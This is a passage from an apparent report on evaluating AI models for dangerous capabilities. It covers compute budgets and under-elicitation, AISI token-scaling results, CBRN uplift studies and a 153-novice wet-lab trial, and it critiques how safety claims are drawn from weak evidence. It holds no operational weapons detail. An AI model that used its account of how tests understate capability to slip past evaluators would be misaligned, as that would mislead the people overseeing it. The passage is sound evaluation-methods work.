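Readers need to know who took the test and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to give the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers should also report pay and time. An expert paid a flat fee has little reason to spend another hour on a hard question, but a bonus for correct answers would provide one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared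 developers' reports with the standard and found that all of them were weak in some areas, including examples of the test material and details of the elicitation.

### How much a larger budget reveals

Under-elicitation means that a test understates what a model can do. One example is Opus 4.6's result on a test of making a program run faster. In Anthropic's standard agent software, the model achieved a 190-fold speed-up, just below the 200-fold that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work. In experimental software, it achieved 427-fold, well above the 300-fold equated with 40 hours. The choice of software therefore determined whether Opus 4.6 passed both thresholds. Two months later, Mythos Preview reached 399-fold in the standard software, so the experimental result was a good indication of what a later model would achieve without the experimental software.

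Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was still below its threshold for automating research, but called this conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model". Most of the automated tests no longer provided useful evidence, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff members thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. These staff members know the work well, but their employer benefits from a reassuring answer.

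The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how scores depend on the number of tokens used. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual range. The table gives the average gain in score when the budget rises from the top of that range to the largest tested.

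| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

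The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any was correct. In half the runs, it also learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Whether such generous scoring is appropriate depends on the threat. An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, but someone with 20 candidate laboratory protocols can't easily tell which is sound.

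For hacking, even the enlarged budgets were too small to show the limit of the models' ability. AISI tested ten models on 71 short security exercises with up to 50 million tokens each, and all ten were still improving at the maximum budget. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most worrying. AISI estimates that one simulated attack on a network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

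McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test of whether a score has levelled off. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it into points per tenfold increase:

slope at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

If a score rises from 60% to 61.2% over the last doubling of the budget, the slope is 1.2/0.301, or about 4 points per tenfold increase. Under this check, a slope below 1 counts as close to level. A developer who wants to rule out a capability could run the same check. If the slope is steep, the result would apply only to people who can't use a larger budget. The check needs repeating for each new model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving, so a budget that was large enough last year may now be too small.

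### What the model adds

A high score on a dangerous-capability test doesn't show that a model makes anyone more dangerous, because people may be able to do the same things without it. Uplift studies measure the model's effect directly by comparing people who have it with people who don't. The group without the model should still have the internet and other existing tools.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which non-experts wrote attack plans on paper for each of the four CBRN domains. One group had help from a model, and the comparison group had a traditional search engine. By one measure, some of the instructions in the model-assisted plans were as good as an expert's in several domains, but the study confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological one. Expert-level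 instructions can occur without a confirmed uplift because people with a search engine do nearly as well, or because the groups are too small to show a difference.

The Amazon study also tested whether the model improves existing plans. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plans with it on the second. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra day. Having another group revise its plans with only the search engine would have shown how much the extra day contributed.

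In Anthropic's protocol trial for Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol. The April 2026 card compares these groups:

| Group | Size | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Not stated in the text |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
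| Mythos Preview as an agent, without a person | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group. The text gives no intervals, but it reports that the best protocol had two failures and that all but two participants had at least four. If the standard deviation between participants was about 1.2, which fits those details, the 95% interval for the average of 4.3 failures runs from 3.5 to 5.1. That range includes the old threshold of 4.5, so twelve people are too few to tell whether the group crossed it.

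Comparisons with earlier trials are even less certain. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its hours, the Opus 4.6 group had three, and an earlier group with Claude Opus 4 had two and averaged 8.4 failures. The ranking of these three trials follows the number of days rather than the age of the model. The agent runs suggest under-elicitation, since the model did about as well alone as with a trained biologist.

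The size of the uplift also depends on which tools the comparison group has. Anthropic measures uplift relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Giving the comparison group today's other models instead would show how much one more release adds, which would usually be less. This comparison is useful for a single decision but risky as a general rule. If the limit is 5 points per release and each release raises the success rate by 4 points over the last one, five releases add 20 points without any of them exceeding the limit.

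### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial with real laboratory work, run by the non-profit Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, through advertisements in the Boston area. Participants received an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet with all known AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search results. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

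Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result should not be reported as "no uplift", because the interval also includes a doubling of the success rate. For a claim of safety, the upper end of the interval matters more than whether the difference is significant, and the developer should have to show that it lies below the level of concern. Otherwise, developers could most easily support a claim of safety by running a small, noisy study. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND study with 15 teams that found no significant difference between planning with and without a model, but a sample that small could have missed a large effect.

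The main problem in the laboratory trial was a floor effect, because the tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished them, with or without help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without help and 40% with it. In a survey of 77 forecasters and experts before the results came out, the forecasts were 12% and 27%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79.

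The result is more informative in percentage points. A standard calculation puts the difference in completion rates between about 10 points in favour of the internet-only group and 7 points in favour of the AI group. The METR post, by one of the trial's organisers, gives 15 points as an example of an uplift that would matter for policy. The trial is good evidence against an effect of that size, at least for these people, tasks and models.

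Other results suggest a smaller benefit. On one basic task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The analysis of everyone is safer, because AI access could have affected who stayed. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet-only group's, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results are not independent, since the same people took part in every step. Future trials could avoid the floor by making intermediate steps the main outcome from the start.

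The trial measured how much help novices got from the models, which may be much less than the models could have provided. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. But participants who used the models more did no better on the basic task, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

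The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. If a trial found a problem, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. That would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies people already have.
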